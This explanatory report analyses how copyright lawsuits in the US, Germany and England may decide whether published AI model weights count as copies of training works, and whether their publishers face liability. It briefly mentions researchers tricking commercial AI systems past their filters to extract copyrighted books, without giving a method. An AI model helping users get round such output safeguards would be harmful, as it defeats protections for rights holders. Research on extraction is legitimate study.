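# How Copyright Lawsuits Could Decide Who May Publish AI Model Weights

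## How copyright law reaches published model weights

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which the model learns in training and which determine its behavior. Some developers keep the file on their own servers. Others, such as Meta with its Llama models and the Chinese company Alibaba with Qwen, publish it for anyone to download. Whether they may lawfully do so is becoming a question for copyright courts. Developers train models on large collections of books, articles, songs and images, much of it under copyright and used without a license, and the owners have sued. To decide those suits, judges may have to settle whether a file of weights is legally a copy of the works used to train it. If it is, a company that publishes its weights is also publishing those works, and it needs permission or a legal defense.

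### Open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, whether or not it also publishes the training data and code. Developers usually keep the data private. In July 2026 the law firm Reed Smith, advising companies on which kind of model to adopt, warned that users of open weights typically cannot see what went into them. But users can run the model on their own machines, choose how it generates text, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own material.

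A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on its developer's servers. Customers send it text through an app or their own software and receive text back. The developer can put software between the customer and the model, such as a filter that blocks long passages from copyrighted books, and can update that software at any time.

### One book's path through a model

Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* is a convenient example because Kadrey sued Meta, which undoubtedly trained Llama on the book.

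A developer first has to get the text, either by buying a paper copy and scanning it, as Anthropic did with many books, or by downloading a file from a shadow library, an online collection of pirated books and papers. Either method makes a new copy of the whole novel. Torrent software also normally uploads pieces of a file to strangers while it downloads the rest. In *Cognella Inc v Meta Platforms* (2026), the publisher Cognella argues that Meta's torrenting therefore made it a distributor of pirated books before it had trained anything on them. Another group of publishers accuses Meta's executives of authorizing the torrenting of more than 267 terabytes, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued For Allegedly Training Llama On Pirated Books*.

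Next the developer converts the book to plain text and adds it to a training dataset, which creates a second copy. AI companies don't deny that this is a copy, but they argue that the law excuses it.

The next step, training, is harder to assess. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the texts it sees. No part of the resulting file is labeled *Sandman Slim*, and even the people who built the model generally can't point to the weights that hold a given passage, though the passage is sometimes there. The fullest legal account of this problem is *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). Mark Lemley is a Stanford law professor who used to represent AI companies in several of these suits, including Kadrey's, and A. Feder Cooper is a computer scientist at Yale. They gave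 a version of Llama the first few sentences of *Sandman Slim* and got back a different story, though it used the names of Kadrey's characters, which weren't in the prompt. Given a snippet from the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the same model produced nearly all of the book, so whether training leaves a copy in the weights seems to depend on the book.

A developer that publishes a model's weights uploads a copy of the file, and everyone who downloads it makes another. These files are also copies of a novel only if the weights contain the novel.

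Finally, somebody prompts the model, and if its answer is close enough to the novel, the saved answer is a copy, whether or not the weights are. This happens on the developer's servers if the model is closed, but on the user's own machine if it is open, perhaps years after the developer last had anything to do with it.

The dispute over the downloaded file and the training dataset is about whether the law excuses the copying, but lawyers still disagree on whether the weights or their publication involve a copy at all.

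### The rights and the defenses

US copyright law gives a copyright owner several exclusive rights. The two that matter most for published model weights are the right to reproduce the work in copies and the right to distribute copies to the public. Section 101 of the Copyright Act defines a "copy" as a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning recorded stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it, with or without a machine, for more than a fleeting moment. The form of storage doesn't matter, so a hard drive that holds a novel as 1s and 0s holds a copy of it. A copy can also be partial, as long as it contains more than a trivial amount of the protected text.

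Direct infringement means doing one of these reserved acts yourself without permission or excuse. The rights holder doesn't have to prove that the infringer knew about the infringement or meant any harm.

Secondary liability is responsibility for somebody else's infringement, and it comes in two forms. Contributory infringement requires intent. Since the Supreme Court's *Cox* ruling of March 2026, a plaintiff must show that intent by proving that the defendant induced the infringement or tailored a service to it. Vicarious liability falls on someone who profits from an infringement and has the right and ability to stop it. Both forms require that someone else infringed directly.

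Fair use is the main defense. Courts decide whether it excuses unlicensed copying by weighing four factors, which Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* lists as the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. Courts have split on how fair use applies to AI training. The first appeals ruling went against a start-up that had built a legal search tool, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported in September 2026.

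### Two routes to the publisher of weights

A rights holder who wants to hold a company liable for publishing weights has two ways to go about it.

On the first view, the weights are themselves a copy of the work. Lemley and Cooper explain that creating the model would then be direct infringement, and so would making another copy of it, as when a company downloads Llama 3 weights to its server. This would be true even if nobody ever prompted the model to output the work. The model's publisher would reproduce the work by uploading the file and distribute it with every download. People who download the file would also infringe, most of them unknowingly.

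Showing that a developer trained on a book is not enough to show that the model's weights contain a copy of it. Some plaintiffs have argued that a model is an unauthorized adaptation of everything it was trained on, but US judges have mostly rejected this argument, and the judge in Kadrey's case called it "nonsensical". The rights holder has to show that the particular work is in the weights, which in practice means extracting it from them. As of Lemley and Cooper's 2026 paper, no US court had ruled on whether weights can be a copy in this sense. Abroad, a Munich court found in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, and the English High Court found that same month that the image generator Stable Diffusion contained no copies.

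The second route treats the weights as a tool. Lemley and Cooper compare what the file stores to a set of ingredients, which become a copyrighted text only if someone combines them in just the right way. On this view, the copy is made when the model writes it out, and the person who prompted the model made it. The publisher can face only secondary liability, so the rights holder must find a user who infringed and then show that the publisher induced the infringement, tailored the model to it, or both profited from it and had control over it. That is hard to prove against a company that gave away a general-purpose file. The Supreme Court's 1984 *Sony* decision on video recorders makes it harder, because under that decision selling a product with substantial lawful uses does not by itself make the seller a contributor to infringement.

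Lemley and Cooper tentatively expect courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work if extracting the work takes little effort, but not if it takes a great deal. On that test, the same Llama model could be an infringing copy of *Harry Potter* but merely a tool with respect to *Sandman Slim*. This is awkward for a publisher, which can't release the weights for some books and withhold them for others. Even if a court found that the weights were a copy, fair use might excuse that copy along with the ones in the training dataset.

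### Why the routes weigh differently on open and closed developers

If a court accepts that a model's weights contain a few hundred novels, each of the many copies of the model inside a closed developer's company might infringe, but the developer has not given any of them to the public. An open developer distributes copies to anyone who downloads the weights. Lemley and Cooper conclude that damages exposure may be greater for open models than for closed ones. How much greater is hard to say, partly because US statutory damages (the fixed range a rights holder can claim without proving a loss) are awarded per infringed work, not per copy, so a million downloads of the model would not multiply the award by a million.

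Filters widen the gap. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors over the training of Claude, the judge assumed for the sake of argument that the model retained compressed copies of the books. Clifford Chance recounts that this did Anthropic little harm, because software around the model screened inputs and outputs, and the plaintiffs did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court might also treat a copy as too trivial to count if nobody can practically access it, though they admit this would extend existing doctrine. Filters are also less reliable than this argument requires. In January 2026, researchers extracted large stretches of copyrighted books from four commercial systems, two of which they did not have to trick.

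An open developer can hardly make these arguments. It can ship a filter with the weights, but Reed Smith points out that users who fine-tune the model or alter the filter lose the protection, sometimes by accident. The firm adds that many closed providers promise to cover customers sued by rights holders over the model's output, usually if they leave the filters on, while the standard open licenses disclaim everything. Open developers also give their opponents better evidence, because anyone can download the weights and test for a given book with whatever method works best, whereas outsiders testing a closed model have to get past its safeguards first.

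The second route arguably favors open developers instead. A closed developer runs the model that produces the infringing passage, so a plaintiff can accuse it of direct infringement without having to find a user who infringed. In 2025 the judge in the combined suits against OpenAI declined to dismiss claims that some of its models' outputs were too similar to the plaintiffs' works. A closed developer also collects subscription fees and can cut off customers, which is roughly the profit and control that vicarious liability requires. A developer that has released its weights cannot control what strangers do with them and in most cases earns nothing from it. Which route a court takes therefore matters much more to open developers than to closed ones.

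### A hundred-odd lawsuits and no rule-maker

Courts have many chances to decide how copyright law applies to published weights. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map of US cases by the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed 139 suits on August 31, 2026. The July version listed 128, and the site's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025) listed 65 the previous December, so the total more than doubled in nine months. These totals overstate the number of live disputes. The site counts every case filed, even if a court later merges it with another, and the map includes suits that have been settled or dismissed, some shareholder actions, and cases against shadow libraries themselves. Lemley and Cooper put the number still pending at more than one hundred. Most complaints plead direct infringement and many add secondary claims, according to the site's chart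 of cases by legal theory.

More than a dozen of the suits on the August map name Meta, the best-known American publisher of weights. Fortune (2026) reported that five publishing houses and the novelist Scott Turow sued the company and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in May 2026 over the training of Llama. They want payment and, in the words of the Association of American Publishers, "an order to destroy all infringing copies" that the defendants possess or control. That order would cover Llama's weights if they are an infringing copy.

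"Unplanned governance" here means rules on who may release a model that arise as by-products of private suits about something else. The parties argue over money and permission, and a judge can rule only on the claims and evidence they bring. Kadrey and his fellow authors lost in 2025 partly because, in the judge's view, they had barely argued the one theory of market harm that might have won. Nobody in such a case is responsible for asking whether the public would be better or worse off if fewer companies released their weights. Lemley and Cooper, who do ask, think the greater legal risk for open developers makes little sense as policy but seems to follow from applying the statute strictly.

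The most closely watched case is against OpenAI, whose main products are closed. It combines suits by the Authors Guild, the *New York Times* and others before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that on November 6 Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, including publishers' associations, Hollywood unions, library groups, venture capitalists and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. His ruling would not bind the judges hearing the cases against Meta, but both sides in those cases would certainly cite it. Appeals will probably follow, and Clifford Chance expects certainty to take several years unless legislators act first.

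## The view that published weights are copies of the works

No American judge has yet had to decide whether a file of weights is a copy of a book, but a court in Munich has twice accepted a European version of the argument that it can be one.

### From section 101 to the download

Under Section 101, a copy requires a material object and a stable recording, and a file of weights easily meets both requirements. The disk that holds the file is a material object, and the weights are stable because they change only when somebody trains the model further, not when people use it. The remaining question is whether the weights embody a particular novel, and Congress defined this broadly. A work can be fixed "by any method now known or later developed", and it is enough that people can perceive it "with the aid of a machine or device". A rights holder therefore has to show that a machine can reliably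 turn the file back into her book, but she doesn't have to find the particular numbers that hold it, just as she wouldn't have to read the 1s and 0s on a pirate's hard drive.

Cooper and James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, extended this argument in a 2025 article, *The Files Are in the Computer*. Given the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, continues with the opening of the first Harry Potter book, word for word. The text can't come from the prompt, which contains almost none of those words, or from the software that picks each token, which only chooses among probabilities the model produces. Chance is also an implausible explanation, because Lemley and Cooper report that when researchers tested passages from books a model could not have seen, such as sequels published after its training, the odds of a verbatim match were at best about 1 in 10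 quadrillion. That leaves the weights as the source. Cooper and Grimmelmann write that extraction "is a symptom of memorization in the model, not its cause". If so, the book was in the weights before anyone typed a prompt.

The statute requires a copy to be stable, and a chatbot's varying answers to the same question don't necessarily show that the weights fail this requirement. The variation comes from the software that selects tokens, which often draws them at random in proportion to their probabilities. If a user sets the software to always take the most probable token, the same prompt on the same machine generally gives the same text.

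The US Copyright Office sided with rights holders on this point in its 2025 report on AI training. It reasoned that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is a fixed copy too. Lemley and Cooper object that the office cited no case for this, and courts don't have to follow it.

Publication adds little legal difficulty. If the file contains the novel, every upload and download makes another copy of the novel, and offering the file to the public distributes it. Case law also suggests that it doesn't matter whether anyone ever reads the novel. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, declined to distinguish copies made partway through a project from finished ones. In 2007, another appeals court calculated damages for copies of software that nobody had used.

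The statute gives this view less support than it seems to, because Section 101 also requires that the embodiment be made "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, that means only an authorized copy is a copy, so nobody could ever infringe by copying. Courts have ignored the problem, or perhaps never noticed it. Lemley and Cooper don't expect any judge to adopt the literal reading, but they infer that the wording alone can't settle a hard case like weights, and that judges will have to rely on policy and the purpose of the law.

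### Two rulings in Munich

Both Munich cases were brought by GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers. The first, against two OpenAI companies, concerned song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them verbatim in response to simple requests.

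On November 11, 2025, the court largely agreed. It compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers and decided that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by chance. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court held that the parameters contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that storing them only as probability values made no difference. European law defines reproduction even more broadly than section 101 does, covering copies made by any means and in any form.

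The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It also ordered the company to disclose information and pay damages, but dismissed a claim that OpenAI had harmed the authors by attributing garbled lyrics to them. OpenAI's appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich was still undecided in August 2026, when the law firm Simmons & Simmons published *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

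GEMA's other case was against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs on request. LG München I (2026), the ruling of July 31, 2026, explains the judges' reasoning at length and is the best source for challenges to the copy theory. GEMA sued over the music of six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5", but not over the lyrics, so it could use the lyrics as prompts to test whether the software reproduced the music. It entered a song's original words, its title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", with no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno's software returned recordings with recognizably the original tunes.

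Suno admitted that it had trained on the songs, but accused GEMA of provoking the results with thousands of elaborate prompts. The judges counted 338 prompts for the six songs, including four for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 for the German hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht". The judges also pointed out that words don't determine a tune, since the same text can be set as a slow ballad or a fast dance track.

This is good evidence that the model had retained something of the songs, but it doesn't show how much. GEMA submitted one output per song and said it had chosen the most striking. The judges thought one was enough, and they refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert on whether the model stored the songs. They relied instead on the comparison and on published research, including Cooper and Grimmelmann's article and a 2025 study. That study found that Suno's model came close to the original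 music even when the prompt was nonsense that sounded like the lyrics.

The judges also rejected Suno's legal arguments. Suno said the model was far too small to hold its training data, and the judges replied that GEMA claimed only that it held six songs. Suno also said that statistical findings spread over a network are not a distinct, identifiable object, and cited a European ruling that the taste of a food cannot be a copyright work. The judges answered that the ruling concerned what counts as a work, and that in any case this dispute was about music, not taste. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards the sounds people can't hear and is still a copy, and to a type of JPEG that scatters a picture's information across the file.

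The most important passage for open models is an aside in which the judges wrote that a copy exists even if perceiving the work takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. A developer that publishes weights gives everyone that access. Neither GEMA case involved published weights, so the point is untested, but on this reasoning a student in Berlin who saves an open model on a laptop also stores any songs it memorized.

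Reed Smith, in *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, stresses that training abroad gives no protection. The German court took jurisdiction over Suno's training in the United States and held that it infringed, though only collecting societies can bring such a claim in Germany. It held separately that the copies in models on German servers infringe German law.

The judges rejected GEMA's theory that Suno had made the songs "available to the public". SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) explains that this right requires people to be able to get the work when they choose, and a user who may need 176 tries to get a song can't do that. GEMA won instead on a broader right to communicate works to the public. A publisher of weights might use Suno's argument, but it would help only against the part of a claim about public access, not the part about copying.

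A European developer also has fewer defenses once a court finds a copy, because the European Union has no general fair use defense. It does have an exception for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis to find patterns. In both cases the Munich court held that this exception covers the copies a developer makes while preparing a dataset, but not those that remain in the model. Meese (2025) reports this for the OpenAI ruling in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. The Suno judges explained more fully that a song that remains in the parameters serves no further analysis, and that if the exception covered it, musicians would bear the whole risk of memorization without payment. Stober and Dornis (2025), in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, go further and deny that training a generative model is data mining at all. They add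 that memorization would be a copyright problem whatever one thinks about the exceptions.

The court ordered Suno to stop storing the six songs in its models in Germany and to stop using them for training in the United States, or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation. For four of the songs, Suno must also disclose its use and revenue and pay damages. GEMA can enforce the main prohibitions before the case is over if it provides €150,000 in security for each. In *Court rules in favour of music creators*, GEMA interprets the ruling to mean that AI companies need licenses for its repertoire, which GEMA sells. The judgment was not yet final in mid-August 2026, according to SKW Schwarz.

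GEMA's two wins give the copy theory less support than they seem to, because the same chamber decided both cases, partly in the same words. The chamber also declined Suno's request to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice. The appeal in the OpenAI case will be the first time other judges examine the reasoning.

### The opposite answer in London

In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled on a case about Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. The photo agency Getty Images had sued its developer, Stability AI. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it couldn't show that any training had happened in Britain. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by supplying the model there.

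The judge accepted that something intangible, like a downloadable model, can be an infringing copy, but held that this model wasn't one because it had never contained the photographs. Lemley and Cooper quote the finding that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values associated with billions of training images", and that any single image has only a limited effect on the parameters.

Differences in the law explain some of the gap between the London and Munich rulings, but probably not much, since English law also treats electronic storage as copying. The claimants' arguments differed more. Getty argued that a model is an infringing copy if making it involved copying, even if nothing remained afterwards, while GEMA argued that the songs did remain in the model.

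The type of model explains even less. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step, while ChatGPT predicts tokens. But the Munich court found copies in Suno's software, which includes a diffusion model, and researchers have extracted training images from Stable Diffusion itself.

Most of the difference comes from the evidence. GEMA compared six songs with six outputs. Getty's remaining claim didn't depend on showing that the model could reproduce particular photographs, and the finding about "billions of training images" addressed a claim about the whole collection. The ruling leaves open how an English court would treat a single photograph extracted from the weights. The judge also accepted that a download can be an infringing copy, so the win gives publishers of weights only limited reassurance. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to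 appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy.

### Why US judges rejected a broader claim

American plaintiffs started with a much more ambitious theory. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, brought by artists, and in Kadrey's suit against Meta, they argued that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. A derivative work is an adaptation, such as a translation or a film version, and the right to make one belongs to the copyright owner. The plaintiffs in Kadrey's suit argued that Llama could not function without the expressive information Meta had extracted from their books. If courts had accepted this theory, a plaintiff would have needed to show only that a book was in the training data, and publishing nearly any open-weight model would have required licenses or a fair use defense.

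Judges dismissed this claim in both cases in 2023. Lemley and Cooper explain that they did so because an adaptation, like a copy, infringes only if it is substantially similar to the protected expression in the original. The Ninth Circuit had said so in 1984, in a dispute over a Steven Spielberg film. A work doesn't infringe merely because a book was used to make it. Judges have since rejected the same argument about outputs, most recently in May 2026, when a New York judge refused to treat songs from a music generator as adaptations simply because the developer had trained the model on the plaintiffs' music.

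The broad theory also has a physical problem. In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, boasted that the company had compressed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, enough to store a letter or two of plain text. A file that size can't contain all of those images, though it could contain a few of them.

The narrower claim survives because a plaintiff who has extracted a chapter can compare it with the original. The judges rejected the earlier claims because the plaintiffs had not compared their works with the alleged copy. The early rulings also didn't address copies that remain in a model.

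In *Andersen*, the artists rewrote their complaint to allege, quoting Mostaque, that Stable Diffusion stores their works in compressed form. The judge had dismissed the earlier version, but in August 2024 he let the new one go ahead. He held that the claim could proceed at that stage even if the works existed in the model only as mathematical representations. He was ruling on the allegations, which the artists still have to prove.

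### Compression, video games and copies nobody sees

Critics of the copy view first object to comparing a model to a compressed file. The law professor Matthew Sag thinks that talk of "compression" misleads courts because it makes people imagine an MP3 or a ZIP file. An MP3 stores one song and plays back the same slightly degraded version every time, but most of what a model retains is nothing like that. The writer Ted Chiang described ChatGPT in 2023 as a blurry JPEG of the web, and the critics would be right if the blur were even. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that the blur is uneven, because the model has kept most of its training data only as vague patterns but some passages exactly. Sag's point is therefore a good reason not to call the whole model a compressed archive, but it doesn't apply to a passage the model can reproduce in full.

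In a related reply, Adi Haviv and colleagues (2026) compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan contains traces of what the person saw, but the recognizable image appears only when a separate system rebuilds it. Lemley and Cooper think this comparison is factually wrong, because in extraction the model under test produces the text itself, with no separate system that could supply the missing material.

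The comparison with Microsoft Word is harder to dismiss, because Word can produce every novel ever written and nobody thinks it contains them. Lemley and Cooper distinguish the cases by asking how much the user has to put in. To get *Hamlet* out of Word, you have to type *Hamlet*, whereas a short snippet was enough to get nearly a whole Harry Potter book out of Llama. A work that emerges only after hundreds of attempts falls in between, and their test, which is based on how easily a work comes out, has to draw a line there.

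Both sides can draw analogies to video games. What appears on the screen depends on the player, so no particular round exists in the machine beforehand. Courts in the early 1980s nevertheless held that a game's sights and sounds were fixed, because so much of them repeats from one round to the next. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the Ninth Circuit found that a company infringed by selling new levels for a game, although its files contained none of the artwork, only instructions for which images to place where. Rights holders can argue that weights are likewise instructions for rebuilding a book.

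In *Micro Star*, though, the artwork was stored in fixed form on the player's computer, and the instructions only pointed to it. A model has no stored book to point to, apart from whatever is in the weights. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a closer comparison is *No Man's Sky*, a game that generates planets partly at random when the player arrives. They expect a court would say that a planet doesn't exist in the game until then. If a model produces a book once in a thousand tries, it is odd to say that the book was in the weights all along without saying the same of the other 999 texts and of all the others the model could produce, which outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. The best reply is that the book can be vastly more probable than any one of the other texts, because the model trained on it. Lemley and Cooper take this reply seriously but doubt that it is enough.

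Others accept that the book is in the file but ask why the law should care about a copy that nobody sees. Some case law supports them. In 2008 a New York appeals court held that data passing through a buffer for about a second is not a copy, and the Ninth Circuit has suggested that storing material nobody can access might not infringe. But a file of weights doesn't empty itself as a buffer does. Courts have also protected unpublished letters, which hardly anyone was meant to read. They have repeatedly rejected the general idea that copyright covers only what communicates to people, though the legal scholar Jay Dratler has observed that it keeps coming back.

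A related argument is that an inaccessible copy is too trivial to count. It is based on cases such as those in which a painting appears briefly in the background of a film. Jessica Silbey and Samantha Zyontz studied cases about trivial copying and found that this defense usually fails.

Lemley and Cooper would like the argument to succeed. Ideally, they would delete the word "reproduced" from the statute's definition, so that the law covers only copies that people can perceive or that reach them. Models would then no longer count as copies, but outputs that closely match a book would still infringe. They doubt that Congress would make only that change, given the power of industry lobbyists, so they suggest that judges could reach the same result by extending the buffer cases.

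## The view that published weights are a tool with lawful uses

If a court decides that a file of weights is not a copy of the books used to train it, a novelist whose work the model reproduces can still sue the company that published the file. But she would have to argue that the company is responsible for what a user did on his own computer. The Supreme Court has considered that kind of claim three times under the current Copyright Act, and the company that supplied the technology won twice.

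### Video recorders and file sharing

The first case began in the 1970s, when Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder. People used it to copy films off the television, and the studios argued that Sony had sold it knowing they would. In 1984 the Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Most owners recorded programs to watch later, which the majority considered fair use, and copyright owners had consented to roughly 9 percent of this recording. The Court held that selling the Betamax to the public did not make Sony a contributor to infringement, because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

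The Copyright Act doesn't mention secondary liability, so the majority in Sony v. Universal borrowed a rule from patent law, which lets people sell ordinary goods even if some buyers use them to infringe a patent. The usual remedy, an order against selling video recorders, would have given two film studios control over a machine they hadn't invented. The argument applies almost unchanged to published weights. A novelist's copyright covers her novel, but an order against a language model would give her a veto over software that most people use for other things, such as fixing code and drafting letters.

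Ben Anderson, a law student who wrote a note on the subject for a New York University journal, thinks most generative models would pass the *Sony* test. Nobody has measured what share of their output infringes. But in a later case Justice Stephen Breyer thought about 10 percent lawful use was enough, and the lawful share for a chatbot is probably far higher.

Unlike Sony, which had no contact with its customers after the sale, Napster stayed connected to its users. Its program, released in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers, and the company's server kept a list of who had which songs. Record companies sued, and in 2001 the Ninth Circuit upheld most of an order against Napster. The judges agreed that under *Sony* they couldn't presume from the software's design that Napster knew of infringement. Napster lost because it knew about specific pirated songs and could have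 taken them off the list, but hadn't. The judges also thought it was vicariously liable, because it could remove users and the free music attracted them.

Grokster and StreamCast gave away similar software that needed no central list, so they couldn't see or stop what people copied with it. A developer that publishes weights is in much the same position. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the two companies, but in 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling, mainly because of how they had promoted the software. They had courted Napster's former users, made no attempt to filter out pirated files, and sold advertising that brought in more money as copying increased. The Court held that *Sony* only stops judges from inferring a bad intention from the product, and doesn't protect a company whose words and actions reveal one. It added that failing to filter would not have been enough by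 itself to make the companies liable. That matters to publishers of weights, who can't filter anything after release.

### Cox v. Sony Music

The appeals courts also used a looser test, which made a company liable if it knew about someone's infringement and materially contributed to it. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) dates this test back more than 50 years. Napster lost under it, and Cox Communications, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, initially did too.

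A firm working for Sony Music and other record companies monitored file-sharing networks and, in about two years, sent Cox 163,148 notices tracing pirated music to its subscribers' connections. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands who hadn't paid their bills. A Virginia jury ordered it to pay $1 billion for infringing 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit threw out the finding of vicarious liability but upheld the finding of contributory liability, reasoning that supplying a product to someone you know will use it to infringe is culpable enough.

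On March 25, 2026, all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider isn't liable merely because it knows about infringement and does too little to stop it. The provider must intend people to use its service for infringement, and a plaintiff can prove that intent in only two ways. One is to show that the provider induced infringement through specific acts, as Grokster did. The other is to show that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had told its subscribers not to infringe, and internet service has many lawful uses. Thomas stopped at these two mainly because judges, not Congress, had created secondary liability in copyright, and the Court was "loath to expand" it.

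The contributory half of *Napster* probably doesn't survive this, since it rested on what the company knew and failed to do.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result. She pointed out that *Grokster* had expressly left room for other common-law theories, such as aiding and abetting, which covers people who intentionally help a wrongdoer succeed. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who says his last provider cut him off for piracy. She would have ruled for Cox because it knew which connections people had used to infringe but not who had used them.

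Publishers of weights would probably win under her test too. She relied on a 2025 case in which Mexico sued American gun manufacturers. The manufacturers knew that some dealers supplied drug cartels, but Mexico could not show that they knew which ones. A company that puts weights on a public website usually knows even less about who downloads them than Cox knew about its subscribers. Her approach would matter more to a closed developer, which has user accounts and can keep records of what people ask for.

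She also warned that the ruling would gut a 1998 law that protects online services from secondary liability if, among other things, they cut off repeat infringers. Thomas replied that the law creates defenses, not liabilities. One small, early sign that she was right is that Google, which textbook publishers are suing over advertisements for counterfeit books, dropped its defense under the 1998 law after *Cox*, as Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026) reported.

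Record companies had won a similar argument against Grande, a Texas internet provider that had received more than 1.3 million infringement notices, according to Stanford's *UMG Recordings v. Grande Communications Networks, LLC*. The Fifth Circuit upheld the finding of liability in 2024 and quoted the Fourth Circuit's reasoning with approval. In April 2026 the Supreme Court vacated that judgment and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider in light of *Cox* (*Grande Communications Networks, LLC v. UMG Recordings, Incorporated*, 2026). Little remains of the 2024 decision without the quoted reasoning. Another provider, RCN, has since told a New Jersey court that its case is the last of this kind that the major labels are still pursuing, Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*. If RCN is right, the remand did not help the labels.

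### Four releases under the Cox test

A general language model such as Llama or Qwen has many lawful uses, so a plaintiff can't show that the developer tailored it to infringement and must instead show that the developer encouraged infringement. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will look for evidence of encouragement in marketing, product design and internal messages. A developer may know from research on memorization that people can extract most of a Harry Potter book from its model. After *Cox*, that knowledge doesn't make the developer liable, just as receiving 163,148 infringement notices didn't make Cox liable.

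Advertising an image model as a way to imitate named artists is riskier, though less so than it sounds. Copyright protects an artist's pictures but not her style, so a company encourages infringement if it promises copies of her paintings, but not if it promises only pictures in her style. Anderson gives the example of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Anyone may draw in its style, but its characters are protected, and he thinks people will probably use image generators to copy them.

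The artists' rewritten complaint against Stability AI accused the company of inducement, and the judge let that claim go ahead too. He relied partly on Mostaque's boast about compression and thought it plausible that Stability had built the model to facilitate infringement. *Cox* requires active encouragement through specific acts, and a boast about how a model works is weaker evidence of that than Grokster's pitch to Napster's users.

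Suppose somebody fine-tunes an open model on one novelist's books and publishes the result. If it writes new stories in her manner, it has a substantial lawful use. If it recites her chapters on request and does little else, it is close to what the Court meant by a service tailored to infringement. Many fine-tunes would do some of both, and the justices have never agreed on how much lawful use is enough. Breyer was satisfied with 10 percent in *Grokster*, while Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought the companies hadn't produced enough evidence of lawful use. The *Cox* majority took its definition of tailoring from Ginsburg's opinion without saying whether it shared her stricter view of the evidence. The novelist might not need this theory, because she could directly sue whoever copied her books to make the fine-tune. The company that published the original model would be in the position Sony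 held in the Betamax case.

Releasing weights with scripts that download pirated books would resemble the conduct alleged in *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*. Abdi Nazemian and two other authors say that NVIDIA trained its Megatron language models on The Pile, a dataset that included about 196,640 pirated books, and gave customers scripts that downloaded The Pile and prepared it for training. NVIDIA (2026) argued that its toolkit as a whole, the NeMo Megatron Framework, was a general-purpose platform and that the plaintiffs accused it only of knowledge and inaction.

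On May 5, 2026, Judge Jon Tigar refused to dismiss the contributory claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* explains that he considered the scripts, not the whole toolkit, and that the plaintiffs had alleged the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement. He also accepted the inducement theory, reasoning that writing and distributing the code was active encouragement and that the plaintiffs didn't have to allege any advertising.

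This ruling was only on the allegations, and NVIDIA has a decent answer for when the court considers the evidence. The Pile contains much more than those books, and NVIDIA says it trained one of the models on other parts. A script that downloads the whole dataset therefore has some lawful use, unless Tigar narrows the question again, this time to the part of the script that fetches the books.

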